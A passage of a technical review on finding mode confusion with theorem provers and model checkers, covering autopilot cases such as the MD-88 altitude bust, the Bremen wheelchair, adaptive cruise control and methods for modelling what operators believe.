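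To look for mode confusion, they tried to prove in PVS a property they expected to be false: in any valid state, only crew inputs change the mode. This property is stricter than the one above because it has no annunciator clause, so every automatic mode change violates it, whether or not the pilots can see the change. PVS proved the cases it could by brute force, and the cases left over were the indirect mode changes. In one of them, the aircraft exceeds its maximum speed while the flight director is off, and the flight director comes on by itself with the basic roll and pitch modes active.

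Miller and Potts published the full results the following year. They found three indirect mode changes:

1. The aircraft goes too fast while the flight director is off or its cues are hidden, and the cues appear.
2. An armed navigation mode stays armed for a required minimum time and moves to a second armed stage.
3. An armed navigation mode captures its signal.

They also searched for ignored crew inputs, which they defined as pilot actions that change no mode, and found seven. One was pressing the go-around switch when go-around was already active. Another was turning the wheel that sets pitch or vertical speed while the flight director was off.

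Miller and Potts inferred the second case from a condition that PVS left unproved. The condition was that the flight director must already be on whenever a pilot turns the wheel. Nothing in the model required this, so they concluded that the wheel does nothing when the flight director is off.

They then listed the seven known cases as exceptions, and PVS proved in a little over a minute that there were no others. They could rerun the proof whenever the model changed, which was useful because they kept making small mistakes as they added modes. They checked for inconsistent behaviour in a similar way, proving that the heading, navigation and vertical speed buttons each switched their mode on and off in every state. They knew this proof would fail as soon as they added the approach mode, because the full specification disables the vertical speed button during part of an approach. They would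 then have to state that exception explicitly.

### The same logic in three model checkers

Proving things in PVS this way amounts to searching through states, and Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, wanted to know whether model checkers, which are built for searching, would do it better. They rebuilt the mode logic in three of them: Murφ from Stanford, SMV from Carnegie Mellon and Spin from Bell Labs. The model had seven flight modes, the flight director, and flags for the autopilot and for excessive speed. Its variables had more than 6,000 possible combinations, but rules such as "exactly one roll mode is active when the flight director is on" left only 242 reachable. With 14 possible events in each state, there were 3,388 transitions to check.

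| Tool | Method | Reported time | What the analyst gets when a property fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVS | Theorem proving | A little over a minute for the final ignored-inputs proof | Unproved formulas to interpret |
| Murφ | Model checking | Under 2 seconds for about 30 properties | A printed sequence of states |
| SMV | Model checking | Just over half a second for about 30 properties | A printed sequence of states |
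| Spin | Model checking | Under 2 seconds for a full search | A sequence that a simulator can replay, with the relevant line of the model highlighted |

The run times are a poor guide to which tool is best. Lüttgen and Carreno warned that the model was too small for a fair comparison even among the model checkers. A minute of computing also matters less than the analyst's time, which differed substantially between the tools. They found that interpreting a failed proof often took longer than reading a counterexample, and usually required a better understanding of the system.

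Each model checker had drawbacks. A mode change involves two successive states, so Murφ and Spin could test properties of mode changes only if the model kept a copy of the previous modes, which doubled the number of mode variables. SMV needed no copies because its logic has an operator for "in every next state", but its modelling language resembles a hardware description language and was less comfortable to write. Spin is intended for programs that exchange messages. It crashed on the two false properties, although it still saved the counterexamples.

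Spin had also done badly on a variant of this system in an earlier study, *Flight Guidance System Validation Using SPIN* (Naydich and Nowakowski, 1998), which tried to verify the Rockwell Collins specification. According to Lüttgen and Carreno, the attempt failed because there were too many states to search, and they suspected that this was largely due to how the model was built. If they were right, the modeller's skill can matter more than the choice of tool.

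Model checking looks like the better choice for mode logic alone, because there are few states and the analyst mostly wants to know how the system gets into a bad one. Theorem proving handles altitudes and speeds better, but that would matter only if the model included the control laws.

The NASA and Rockwell Collins team went on to use both. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), whom Rosenkrans quotes, analysed a simplified flight guidance system for a regional jet. Although their analysis "was only partial", they found hidden modes, ignored inputs, unintended side effects, missing feedback about the current mode, and surprises in how the system enters and leaves its off-normal modes. Their analysis covered more of Leveson's catalogue than the earlier searches, which had concentrated on inconsistent behaviour, ignored inputs and indirect changes.

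### Which of the flagged changes matter

The main weakness of these searches is that much of what they flag is intended. None of the three indirect changes that Miller and Potts found is clearly a fault. Designers want guidance to appear when an aircraft is flying too fast, and a navigation mode that captures its signal is doing what the pilot armed it to do. Miller and Potts remarked that the move from one armed stage to the next "probably should not even be considered a mode change", since the crew could hardly detect it.

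With the annunciator clause added, the property would presumably no longer flag the capture or the overspeed change, because the display changes in both. It would still flag the hidden step between armed stages, if that counts as a mode change. So the refined property might flag only the change that its discoverers considered least important.

Other false alarms come from the definitions. The seven ignored inputs include engaging the autopilot outside go-around mode. Engaging the autopilot has an effect, but the formal definition of a mode change covered only the flight director and the flight modes, not the autopilot. Listing this input as ignored everywhere outside go-around mode also seems too broad. The model requires the flight director to be on whenever the autopilot is engaged, so engaging the autopilot with the flight director off should turn the flight director on, which counts as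 a mode change.

Lüttgen and Carreno noticed that the PVS list wrongly included some situations as sources of confusion. The proof could not reveal this because it showed only that every ignored input was on the list, which remains true however many extra entries the list contains. An analyst should also prove that every input on the list is ignored.

One way analysts sort the results is to keep an exception list, so that each new run reports only new cases. Lüttgen and Carreno built theirs step by step, adding the cause of each counterexample and running Murφ again until the property held. But an exception can hide a later mistake. In the 1998 model, overspeed activated pitch mode because the team had not yet added flight level change, the mode that the finished design would select. Flight level change uses the nose to control speed, which is what an aircraft flying too fast needs. The exception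 "overspeed while the flight director is off" covers both versions, so this check would not warn a designer who left pitch mode in place by mistake.

Grouping the flagged cases by cause also makes them easier to review. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, examined the interface between a car's automation and its driver. They found 23 transitions for which the specification allowed more than one behaviour, and traced them all to three ambiguities. They also found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for how the interface should inform the driver.

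People then have to judge whether each flagged change is a problem. Rodriguez and colleagues left this to human factors experts. Miller and Potts wanted pilots, engineers and human factors specialists to review the cases together on the mock-up, and reported that every demonstration of the mock-up had started a vigorous debate. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023), a more recent paper from Leveson's group, adapts a hazard analysis method to the same purpose. The method focuses on the wrong actions a confused operator might take and the losses that could follow. This is a sensible way to rank a long list, since an indirect change that cannot lead to a harmful action can wait.

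A dangerous mode change is hardest to identify when it looks the same as a harmless one. An autopilot captures an altitude on practically every flight. At Toulouse, the capture was dangerous because pitch protection was missing. That protection belongs to the control laws, which a model of the mode logic does not contain, so a search of such a model would list the fatal change among the routine captures without distinguishing it. Butler and colleagues drew this lesson and called for models that include the control laws.

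The example system also left out the more complex vertical navigation modes. Miller and Potts cite an MIT study of 184 incident reports in which 74 percent of the errors involved vertical navigation. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, compared with seven in the model that Lüttgen and Carreno checked. The method worked on realistic logic in these studies, but they did not test it on the modes that confuse pilots most.

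Some confusion involves no mode change. A search for unexpected changes would have flagged nothing on Korean Air Lines flight 007, because its autopilot never left heading mode. Leveson and Palmer ran into a related limit when they studied a pilot error that appeared in many incident reports. They modelled the relevant part of the flight control software and traced the error to a flaw in its requirements. But according to Rodriguez and colleagues, errors of this kind could be identified only by adding a simple model of how the software looked to the person controlling it.

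## Comparing the automation with what the operator believes

Leveson and Palmer studied a pilot error in which the aircraft climbed through the altitude where the crew meant to level off. Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, had described a clear example from a simulator study. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used that example to show how an engineer could model both the automation and the pilot's beliefs, then have a program search for places where they differ.

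Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, reason that if a mode confusion is a mismatch between a system and the operator's model of it, an engineer can look for confusions by writing down both and comparing them. The method has four steps:

1. Write the automation's mode logic as a state machine.
2. Write the operator's model as a second state machine, using training material or interviews, for example.
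3. Decide which states of the automation correspond to each state of the operator's model.
4. Feed both machines the same events, and search every reachable pair of states for one in which they do not correspond.

To put this in logic, call the automation's state *a* and the operator's state *o*. Each event moves both of them, each by its own rules. Let match(*a*) be the state that the operator's model should be in when the automation is in *a*. For every reachable pair (*a*, *o*), the property is:

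*o* = match(*a*)

Several states of the automation can correspond to the same belief. This is deliberate, because a pilot does not need to know everything about an autopilot to use it safely. The state machine for the pilot's beliefs can therefore be smaller than the one for the automation, and there is a fault only if some sequence of events makes the pilot's simpler picture wrong.

An engineer could instead write the pilot's expectation as a formula, as the searches in the previous section did. Leveson and Palmer suggested that a pilot who arms a capture expects the aircraft eventually to reach the altitude and hold it. Some model checkers have an operator for "eventually", but the expectation lapses if the pilot disarms the capture, and Rushby found that exception hard to state in such a logic. The model would also need to represent climbing and altitude in some way. A second state machine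 can represent disarming the capture as an ordinary transition.

### The climb to 5,000 feet

Palmer's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The MD-88 pilot mentioned earlier, who cancelled a capture with a small adjustment, was flying one of these simulators, so no real aircraft left its altitude. Rushby (2002) retells the event in detail in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

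The MD-88's *pitch mode* determines how the aircraft climbs. Vertical speed and altitude hold work much as on the 737, and in airspeed mode the aircraft climbs at whatever rate maintains the set airspeed. In vertical speed or airspeed mode, the aircraft climbs past the altitude set on the panel if altitude capture is not armed.

A fourth pitch mode, capture mode, levels the aircraft off smoothly. When the aircraft gets close to the set altitude with the capture armed, the autopilot enters capture mode by itself and disarms the capture. From then on, only capture mode will stop the climb.

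The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 on the panel, which armed the altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute in vertical speed mode. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the airspeed button. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered capture mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which switched the autopilot from capture back to vertical speed mode.

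Nothing was left to stop the climb. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet as a voice warning sounded.

The pilot was wrong about the cause. The capture had armed, but the autopilot disarmed it just before he touched the wheel. A pilot who believes that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft levels off can explain what he saw only by concluding that it never armed. The annunciator had displayed the change. The window for armed modes went blank, and the pitch window changed to capture mode. But this happened only a tenth of a second before he turned the wheel, so he had almost certainly decided to turn it before there was anything to read.

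### The two machines and the first counterexample

Rushby described the automation with two variables, the pitch mode and whether the capture is armed. The operator's model needs only one variable, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the set altitude. In Rushby's description, pressing the capture button arms the capture, and pressing it again disarms it.

| Event | Automation | Operator's model |
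|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold | Enters that pitch mode | No change |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Arms the capture, or disarms it if already armed | Pilot starts to expect a capture, or stops expecting one |
| Aircraft nears the set altitude | If the capture is armed, enters capture mode and disarms the capture | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the set altitude | If the capture is armed or capture mode is active, enters altitude hold with the capture disarmed | Pilot stops expecting a capture |

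The operator's model contains no capture mode. A pilot may well know about that mode and still regard it as the autopilot's way of carrying out the capture he armed. Rushby's property for matching the two machines is:

expects ↔ armed ∨ (pitch mode = capture)

The double arrow means that the two sides are either both true or both false. The pilot should expect the aircraft to level off exactly when the capture is armed or capture mode is active.

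The model has no altitudes, speeds or dials, and it allows impossible flights, such as one that reaches the altitude before getting near it. These flights can cause false alarms, but they cannot hide the kind of fault Rushby was looking for. If no sequence of events in this model breaks the property, none in a more realistic version will, because the realistic version allows only some of the same sequences.

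He ran the search in Murφ, one of the three model checkers that Lüttgen and Carreno compared. It returned this counterexample in 0.24 seconds on a personal computer of the time:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects a capture | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Holds |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Capture | No | Yes | Holds |
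| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | Fails |

This sequence matches what happened in the simulator, except that it omits the captain's use of airspeed mode, which made no difference. The third row shows an advantage over the searches in the previous section, which would flag the autopilot's entry into capture mode because the pilot did not command it. This program does not flag that change, because the pilot's expectation is still right. It reports only the next step, where that expectation becomes wrong.

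### Three repairs and what each rerun found

Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by examining a specification by hand. They proposed that the capture stay armed until the aircraft was in altitude hold, and that capture mode affect only how the aircraft flew the last part of the climb. In Rushby's model, this meant that nearing the altitude no longer disarms the capture and entering altitude hold always disarms it.

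He ran the search again and found a new counterexample in place of the original, in which the pilot arms the capture and then selects altitude hold. The repaired automation disarms the capture, but the pilot still expects it. For example, a controller might ask the crew to stop at 3,000 feet for a minute on the way to 5,000. When the pilot resumed the climb, the aircraft would go through 5,000 feet, as it did in the simulator.

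Leveson and Palmer's specification contained the same flaw, and their manual analysis had not reported it. They had warned that designers would need to check the repair against the autopilot's other goals. They also thought the logic might need a delay to stop the aircraft switching rapidly between pitch modes. Rushby's model has no clock, so it could not be used to test whether a delay was needed.

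The new flaw had several reasonable fixes. Rushby chose to let altitude hold suspend the capture without disarming it, so the capture takes effect again when the pilot resumes the climb. The next run produced a third counterexample. The pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude and enters capture mode, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. The automation disarms the capture but stays in capture mode, so the aircraft levels off although the pilot has told it not to. This is milder than climbing through an altitude, but it would still surprise the crew.

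Rushby did not think there was an obvious best answer, and for simplicity he made the automation ignore the capture button while capture mode is active. This time the search finished without an error after reaching seven states and trying 41 transitions. Capture can be armed or not in each of the other three pitch modes, which gives six states, and the seventh is capture mode, where it is always armed.

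The last repair is less complete than the result suggests. Rushby wrote both machines as a single set of rules, so when he disabled the button in capture mode, he disabled it in the operator's model too. A pilot who still believes that the button cancels the capture would press it and wrongly expect the aircraft not to level off. The repair works only for a pilot who knows that the button does nothing in capture mode, but the operator's model was supposed to leave that mode out. If Rushby had kept the machines separate, the third counterexample would have come back.

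Rushby acknowledges that tools such as FDR, which compare two separate descriptions directly, suit this kind of check more naturally. Buth, a researcher at the University of Bremen, rebuilt the MD-88 case in FDR in 2001 and preferred it to Murφ, partly because FDR keeps the two models separate.

He also does not know whether his specification matches the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot, and the later counterexamples concern designs that may never have existed. The case does show that the method is quick. Each run took a quarter of a second or less, and he could change either machine and repeat the search within minutes. *Murphi busts an altitude* (Palmer, 1999) is Palmer's own analysis of an automation surprise, done with the same tool.

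### A pilot who forgets

So far the pilot in the model has had a perfect memory. To change this, Rushby added an event that can happen at any time and reverses the pilot's expectation, so that he expects a capture when none is active or expects none when one is. The search then found many errors.

To fix this, Rushby added a light to the automation that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and assumed that the pilot looks at it before every action and corrects his belief. He also relaxed the property so that the two machines must agree only after a pilot's action, which is when a wrong belief can mislead. With these changes, the search found no errors. The pilot's belief could still be wrong as the aircraft neared the altitude, but his next look at the light would correct it.

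This check shows that the light carries enough information, but it gives little evidence that pilots would use it. In the eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, pilots often failed to verify modes that they had selected themselves, so it is optimistic to assume that a pilot will check the light before every action. If an engineer let the simulated pilot skip the light occasionally, the errors would return. Rushby notes that his method does not cover problems such as difficulty in recalling the right model and excessive demands on attention.

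### Error, blocking and augmenting states

Around the same time, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a similar comparison. They represented the machine and the user's model as separate state machines, combined them into one, and searched it for three kinds of bad state. The examples here apply their categories to cases already described.

- In an *error state*, the operator's model is in one mode and the machine is in another. The MD-88 was in an error state from the moment the captain turned the wheel.
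- In a *blocking state*, the machine can make a move that the operator's model does not contain. For a 737 pilot who has never heard of the reversion to level change, every climb in vertical speed mode is a blocking state.
- In an *augmenting state*, the operator's model contains a move that the machine cannot make. The crew of Korean Air Lines flight 007 may have thought that selecting navigation mode would engage it, when the aircraft was too far from its planned track for the autopilot to change over.

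The 737 pilot and the crew of Korean flight 007 both start with correct beliefs about the current mode, which for the pilot is vertical speed mode. An error state follows if the reversion occurs and the pilot does not notice, or if the crew assume that navigation mode has engaged. Finding the earlier states is useful because a designer can see from them which transition the operator doesn't know about or only imagines. The comparison can therefore catch a case like flight 007, which a search for unexpected mode changes would miss.

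Whether a state is blocking or augmenting depends on how much the operator's model includes. If the engineer's model of the pilot includes the reversion, the blocking state disappears, although the aircraft is the same. Later researchers built on this comparison to define *full control*, which requires the operator always to know which commands the machine will accept.

### What the operator can sense

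In Rushby's first model the pilot learns of every relevant event. Real operators miss some. Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, include this in their definition. They complained that nobody had defined "mode" or "mode confusion" rigorously, and they began from what an operator can observe, which excludes the machine's internal state. Their definition has three ingredients:

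- *R* is everything the machine can do in its environment, given physical laws.
- *S*(*R*) is what the operator perceives of it. *S* stands for the senses, which may miss events.
- *M* is the operator's model.

Each of these describes possible sequences of events, and also which events can fail to happen. A *failure* is a pair consisting of a sequence and a set of events that may be blocked after it. Bredereke and Lankenau require that

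traces(*S*(*R*)) ⊆ traces(*M*) and failures(*S*(*R*)) ⊆ failures(*M*)

where traces are the possible sequences and ⊆ means "is contained in". The first condition rules out the operator perceiving something that his model excludes. The second rules out an event failing to happen when his model requires it. Mode confusion, on their definition, is possible exactly when one of these conditions fails for the parts of the behaviour that affect safety.

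The MD-88 breaks the second condition. After the pilot arms the capture, nears the altitude and turns the wheel, the event "levels off at 5,000 feet" can fail to happen. The pilot's model has no such failure. In Degani and Heymann's terms, the first condition excludes blocking states and the second excludes augmenting ones. One difference is that a move the operator cannot perceive does not appear in *S*(*R*).

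The containment is required in only one direction, so the operator's model may allow more than the machine does. A pilot who knows he cannot tell whether the autopilot will capture will not be surprised by either outcome. Rushby's property cannot represent this pilot, because it requires him either to expect a capture or not. But an operator who has to keep several possibilities in mind for a long time will soon have too many to track, so Bredereke and Lankenau recommend that designers add a visible or audible signal wherever the machine makes an internal choice.

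They divide confusions by cause. The operator may fail to observe something, may have incorrect knowledge of the machine, or may know the details but simplify them wrongly when concentrating on safety. A missing observation calls for a new signal, while incorrect knowledge calls for better documentation or a simpler machine.

Hourizi and Johnson, two critics of the research on mode confusion, had argued that avoiding it would not by itself reduce crashes, because the underlying problem is that operators do not perceive enough to track the mode. Bredereke and Lankenau count this as a failure of observation, so it falls within their definition. Their method can identify an event that the operator has to notice, but they leave the practical question of whether he will notice it to psychologists.

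### The Bremen wheelchair

They tried the definition on Rolland, a motorised wheelchair at the University of Bremen with a computer between the joystick and the motors. A ring of sonar sensors and a laser range finder detect obstacles. When the user steers toward one, the software takes the chair past it on whichever side the user seems to want, then steers back. These are indirect mode changes, and the user has had no autopilot training.

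According to Bredereke's slides for a talk, also titled *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, the team worked out the operator's model by interviewing a user, and the chair's actual requirements by studying its C++ code. The two descriptions together took 1,200 lines of CSP, a mathematical language for describing processes. The team compared them using the model checker FDR.

One confusion came to light while they were still writing the models. When the chair drives forward around a curve, its back swings out and may approach an obstacle behind the user's head. The software changes the chair's speed or direction to prevent a collision. The user, who cannot see the obstacle, finds that the chair is not following the joystick. The model checker found this problem again, along with three others:

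- The user's senses work at different speeds, so he may perceive the chair's reaction before its cause.
- When the speed command is zero, the software also sets the steering straight. The user's model did not include this, and it affects whether the chair can get around a tight curve.
- After passing an obstacle, the chair steers back unless the user has moved the joystick in the meantime. The user's simplified model did not keep track of the old joystick position, so it could not predict which would happen.

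The steering case came from wrong knowledge, the joystick case from wrong simplification, and the other two from problems of observation, so one small machine showed all three causes. Writing down separately what the chair does and what the user can see was enough to expose the hidden obstacle before the model checker had run.

The slides also report a proof that no further mode confusion existed. That proof covers only the two descriptions, so it depends on the accuracy of the interview and the code reading behind them. Another user might have held different beliefs about the joystick. The results are still more persuasive than the MD-88 case in one respect, since the team derived the machine's behaviour from working software rather than from a plausible guess. In a longer version, *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau checked their definitions against other researchers'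 informal uses of the terms.

A more recent approach represents uncertain beliefs with probabilities. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* formalises what people may believe about the mode of a partly automated vehicle. A hidden Markov model describes a system whose state an observer has to infer from signals. It can represent a driver who thinks the car is probably steering itself but is not sure. A designer could then ask how likely a wrong belief is, which is often more useful than knowing that one is possible. This requires estimates of how drivers respond to each signal, which a yes-or-no comparison does not need.

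### Confusions that can cause a crash

Bredereke and Lankenau decide which behaviour affects safety before they compare the models. In *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness using Discrete and Continuous Model Checking* (2020), Byrnes and Sturton instead list every possible confusion first, then test whether each could lead to a collision.

They studied the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps either a set speed or a set distance from the car ahead. Their model has seven modes: off, standby, speed control, following, override (while the driver presses the gas), hold (while the car ahead is stopped) and error. For the search, they treated every next mode that the standard allows as something the driver might believe, rather than writing a separate model of the driver's beliefs.

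Four of the six features in Leveson's catalogue became properties. "Direct mode changes only" means that the mode never changes without an action by the driver, much like the property that Butler and colleagues expected to be false. For the other three, the program runs two copies of the cruise control side by side, starts them in the same mode with the same driver input, and checks that they end in the same mode. The properties differ in what else the copies must share:

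| Property | What the two copies share besides mode and driver input | Violations | Could lead to a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Everything else | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | Traffic and other outside inputs, and the car's speed | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | Nothing else | 8 | 8 |
| Direct mode changes only | (one copy only) | 24 | 18 |
| Total | | 116 | 62 |

A violation of determinism is the worst kind for the driver, because even someone who had memorized the standard and could see every internal variable could not predict the next mode. For example, the standard lets the car go from standby to either following or speed control without specifying which.

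To find out which violations matter, Byrnes and Sturton tabulated what a sensible driver would do in each mode he might believe the car to be in. They considered eight scenarios, in which a car ahead and a car behind each speed up or slow down while the driver either continues straight or changes lanes. Suppose he believes the car is in following mode when it is in speed control, and the car ahead brakes. He does nothing, because following mode would slow the car for him, but his car keeps its set speed. After 1.5 seconds he realises his mistake and brakes.

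A second model checker, dReach, handles continuous quantities such as speed and position. It computes the starting conditions from which the confused driver avoids a collision and compares them with those for a driver who knows the mode. A violation counts as dangerous if confusion shrinks this set of safe starting conditions. This check removed 54 of the 116 violations, leaving a designer 62 to start with. Bishop and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from the harmful action.

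The counts depend heavily on the numbers in the model. The cars start only 4.5 metres apart, at speeds of up to 40 metres per second. If the car ahead brakes at the model's maximum of 4.33 metres per second squared and the driver's car keeps its speed, the gap closes in about 1.4 seconds, just before he reacts. With a normal following distance, some of the 62 might be harmless. On the other hand, the model assumes that the driver always notices his mistake within 1.5 seconds, and the pilots who took minutes to notice a missing needle suggest that real operators can take far longer. The ranking is useful, but the total of 62 is not an estimate of how often drivers would be in danger.

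Byrnes and Sturton traced the violations to seven ambiguities. The one they linked to the most violations is which event takes priority when several happen at once. For example, the standard does not specify whether the cruise control goes to following or to standby if the car ahead slows just as the driver presses cancel. They recommend giving priority to errors, then to the driver's inputs, and then to everything else. For other ambiguities, such as the switch between following and speed control, they would rely on the display to show the driver what has happened.

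As written, the standard lets two manufacturers settle the same question differently. A driver who learned in one car could then press the same button in another and wrongly predict the result, even though both cars meet the standard. Rushby suggested a check that would catch this kind of mismatch in aircraft. It would compare the operator's model for an Airbus A320 with the automation of an A340, and the counterexamples would be used to decide what conversion training should cover.

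## Where the operator's model comes from and how good it is

A comparison between an autopilot and a pilot's beliefs about it is only as accurate as the description of those beliefs. Engineers can describe the autopilot's logic because they designed it, but they have to infer what the pilot believes. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) judge that a model of the human is considerably harder to build than a model of the machine or its surroundings. Rushby could write down a plausible belief for the MD-88 because he knew what had happened in the simulator, but an engineer working on a new design has no incident to start from.

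### Manuals and expert ratings

*Modeling the Human in Human Factors* (Rushby, 2001) recommends an operator's model that isn't specific to any one pilot. Its states come from what every pilot can see, such as switches, lamps and displays. Its transitions come from the manual and from the expectation that the system will be fairly simple and regular.

Manuals can be an unreliable source for the operator's model. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, tried to work out from the Boeing 737 operations manual when four of the vertical modes arm, engage and disengage. The manual scattered the rules for one mode over several sections, and it was sometimes incomplete or wrong. For example, an aircraft in vertical navigation may level off at an intermediate altitude that the pilot has set on the panel. The annunciator then shows altitude hold, although vertical navigation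 is still engaged, and only the thrust annunciation beside it indicates this. The instructors knew about this behavior, but the manual did not mention it. Javaux needed a maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and an engineer, and several simulator sessions to complete his list of 44 rules for the four modes.

An engineer who builds both state machines from the same manual will copy its mistakes into both, and the comparison will not find them. One remedy is to write the manual from the autopilot's logic. Javaux (2005), in *Conception des pilotes automatiques et Facteurs Humains*, lists automatically producing standard descriptions of mode transitions among his projects for the Airbus A380. But pilots also learn from flying and from each other. A UC San Diego project on what airline pilots learn about the autopilot in service found that they build up and maintain shared knowledge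 of a new aircraft, and no manual would show that knowledge.

Another way to get the operator's model is to ask experts what a pilot needs to know. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) calls the simplest model that still allows safe and efficient operation the *minimal safe mental model*. In a study for Airbus, Javaux gave seven of the company's instructors and test pilots a questionnaire covering 268 possible mode transitions on the A340. They rated how important it was for the pilot to know each condition of each transition, from 1 ("not at all important") to 4 ("very important"). The minimal model excludes conditions with an average rating below 2.5.

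One of these transitions is the engagement of both autopilots at once. The experts gave high ratings to the approach mode being armed or engaged, to pressing both buttons, and to having the airspeed within its limits. They gave ratings below 2 to the limits on pitch and bank, and to the fact that both autopilots can also be engaged during a go-around or the landing roll. A pilot with the resulting model would sometimes press the second button in a steep bank and find that nothing happened, which the experts evidently considered acceptable.

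The experts' ratings agreed on some transitions and differed widely on others. The experts rated transitions by recalling incidents and thinking of situations in which ignorance would be dangerous, so they could easily overlook a combination that nobody had met. Crow and colleagues give an example from the A320. If the aircraft exceeds its maximum speed in vertical speed mode, the autopilot switches to an "open" mode, which flies toward the altitude set on the panel and gives priority to speed. In an ordinary descent that altitude is below the aircraft, and the switch works well.

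On final approach, however, the crew may already have set the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. If a controller has kept them high, they may select a steep descent to get back to the normal path. If they then extend the flaps too early, the maximum permitted speed drops below their current speed. The autopilot switches to open climb, and the aircraft starts to climb when the crew expect it to descend. This happened several times in airline service. Airbus then offered a version that stays in vertical speed mode and reduces the rate of descent.

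Crow and colleagues rebuilt the case in Murφ with six variables and about ten rules. They gave the pilot a simplified model that left out the rare change to open climb, and the search found the sequence that had surprised the real crews. When they switched to Airbus's later design, the search found no way for a descending aircraft to enter open climb. They acknowledged that this was a reconstruction of a known event. They also proposed putting the experts' ratings into the pilot's half of the model and varying the threshold until the comparison showed which model was both minimal and safe. This would have tested the 2.5 threshold, which is only the midpoint of the scale, but they left it for future work.

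### How pilots forget

The questionnaire covers what pilots should know, which can differ a great deal from what they do know. Javaux, who has a theory of the difference, first tried to measure how hard a rule is by the average number of conditions a pilot must check to know whether the mode will change. If three conditions must all hold, the pilot always checks the first, checks the second only if the first holds, and checks the third only if both hold. If each is true half the time, the average is 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 checks. The rules for engaging altitude hold, level change and vertical speed scored highest because they have complicated exceptions during an approach. But the score did not show what a pilot would get wrong, so Javaux turned to how people store rules in memory.

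He proposed two processes. In *frequential simplification*, pilots forget a rule they rarely encounter, or a single condition that is nearly always true when the rule applies and so never seems to matter. In *inferential simplification*, pilots merge similar rules into a general one and then apply it to cases where it is false.

| Rule on the 737 | What the pilot remembers | Result |
|---|---|---|
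| The altitude hold button works unless the aircraft is following the glideslope, the radio beam that guides it down to the runway | The button works | On approach, the pilot presses it repeatedly and nothing happens |
| In a go-around with both autopilots engaged, the aircraft captures the selected altitude only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above it at the start and the stabiliser trim is suitable | The aircraft captures the selected altitude | The aircraft may climb through it |
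| Vertical speed mode reverts to level change if the speed falls 5 knots below the target and is not increasing | Nothing | The reversion goes unnoticed or comes as a surprise |

Both processes contribute to the go-around error. Pilots forget the two conditions because go-arounds are rare and the conditions are usually true. They also know that the autopilot captures the selected altitude from level change, vertical speed and takeoff modes, so it is natural to assume that it does so from go-around mode too.

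Rushby saw that a program could apply these simplifications to a state machine. He proposed the following procedure for a new design:

1. Write a model of the automation.
2. Write an initial operator's model from the manual or from the design itself.
3. Compare the two, and change the design and the operator's model until they agree.
4. Simplify the operator's model with Javaux's two processes.
5. Compare again, and change the design until even the simplified model predicts it correctly.

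In the last step, the designer should remove any condition that pilots will forget, or make its effect visible. The simplified model could then serve as the basis for the training manual. Javaux and Sherry (1999), in *How a cognitive tutor can improve pilot knowledge of mode transitions*, instead tried to counteract the forgetting with a computer tutor.

The evidence for the theory is encouraging but thin. Javaux considered four factors, which also include the difficulty of chaining several rules together and the design of the controls. He reports that they explained most if not all of the difficulties that instructors had reported or that he found in the literature. He also predicted several difficulties that nobody had reported, and instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena confirmed them. He called these results preliminary and did not give a count of successes and failures. His estimates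 of how often pilots met each condition came from interviews with instructors, some of whom rarely flew regular airline flights.

In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, newer pilots knew less than experienced ones about what an excessive climb rate does in vertical speed mode. This does not fit easily with the theory as Rushby summarizes it, in which pilots leave training with fairly detailed knowledge and lose some of it with experience. The theory implies that new pilots would know rare rules better than experienced ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some gaps exist because nobody taught the rule. A program that starts from the full manual and then simplifies it would overstate what new pilots know.

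### The smallest model that gives full control

An engineer can avoid guessing what pilots believe by working out the minimum they would need to know about the machine. Sébastien Combéfis and Charles Pecheur of the Université catholique de Louvain did this with a property called *full control*. They describe the machine as a state machine with three kinds of event: *commands*, which the operator gives; *observations*, which the machine produces and the operator perceives; and *internal events*, which the operator does not perceive.

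Take any sequence of commands and observations that is possible both for the machine and in the operator's model. Call the machine's state after it *m* and the operator's state *u*. Because of internal events, there may be several possible values of *m*. The operator has full control if, for every such sequence and every possible *m*:

commands(*m*) = commands(*u*) and observations(*m*) ⊆ observations(*u*)

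The operator therefore knows exactly which commands the machine will accept, and never sees something he thought impossible. He may still expect an observation that does not come, so what the check catches depends on which observations the engineer lists. On the MD-88, it would catch the missed altitude only if the engineer had listed "climbs past the set altitude" as an observation. If "levels off" were the only one listed, the check would not treat its absence as a violation.

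As a small example, suppose that an aircraft's laser marker cuts out when it overheats and will not switch on again until it has cooled:

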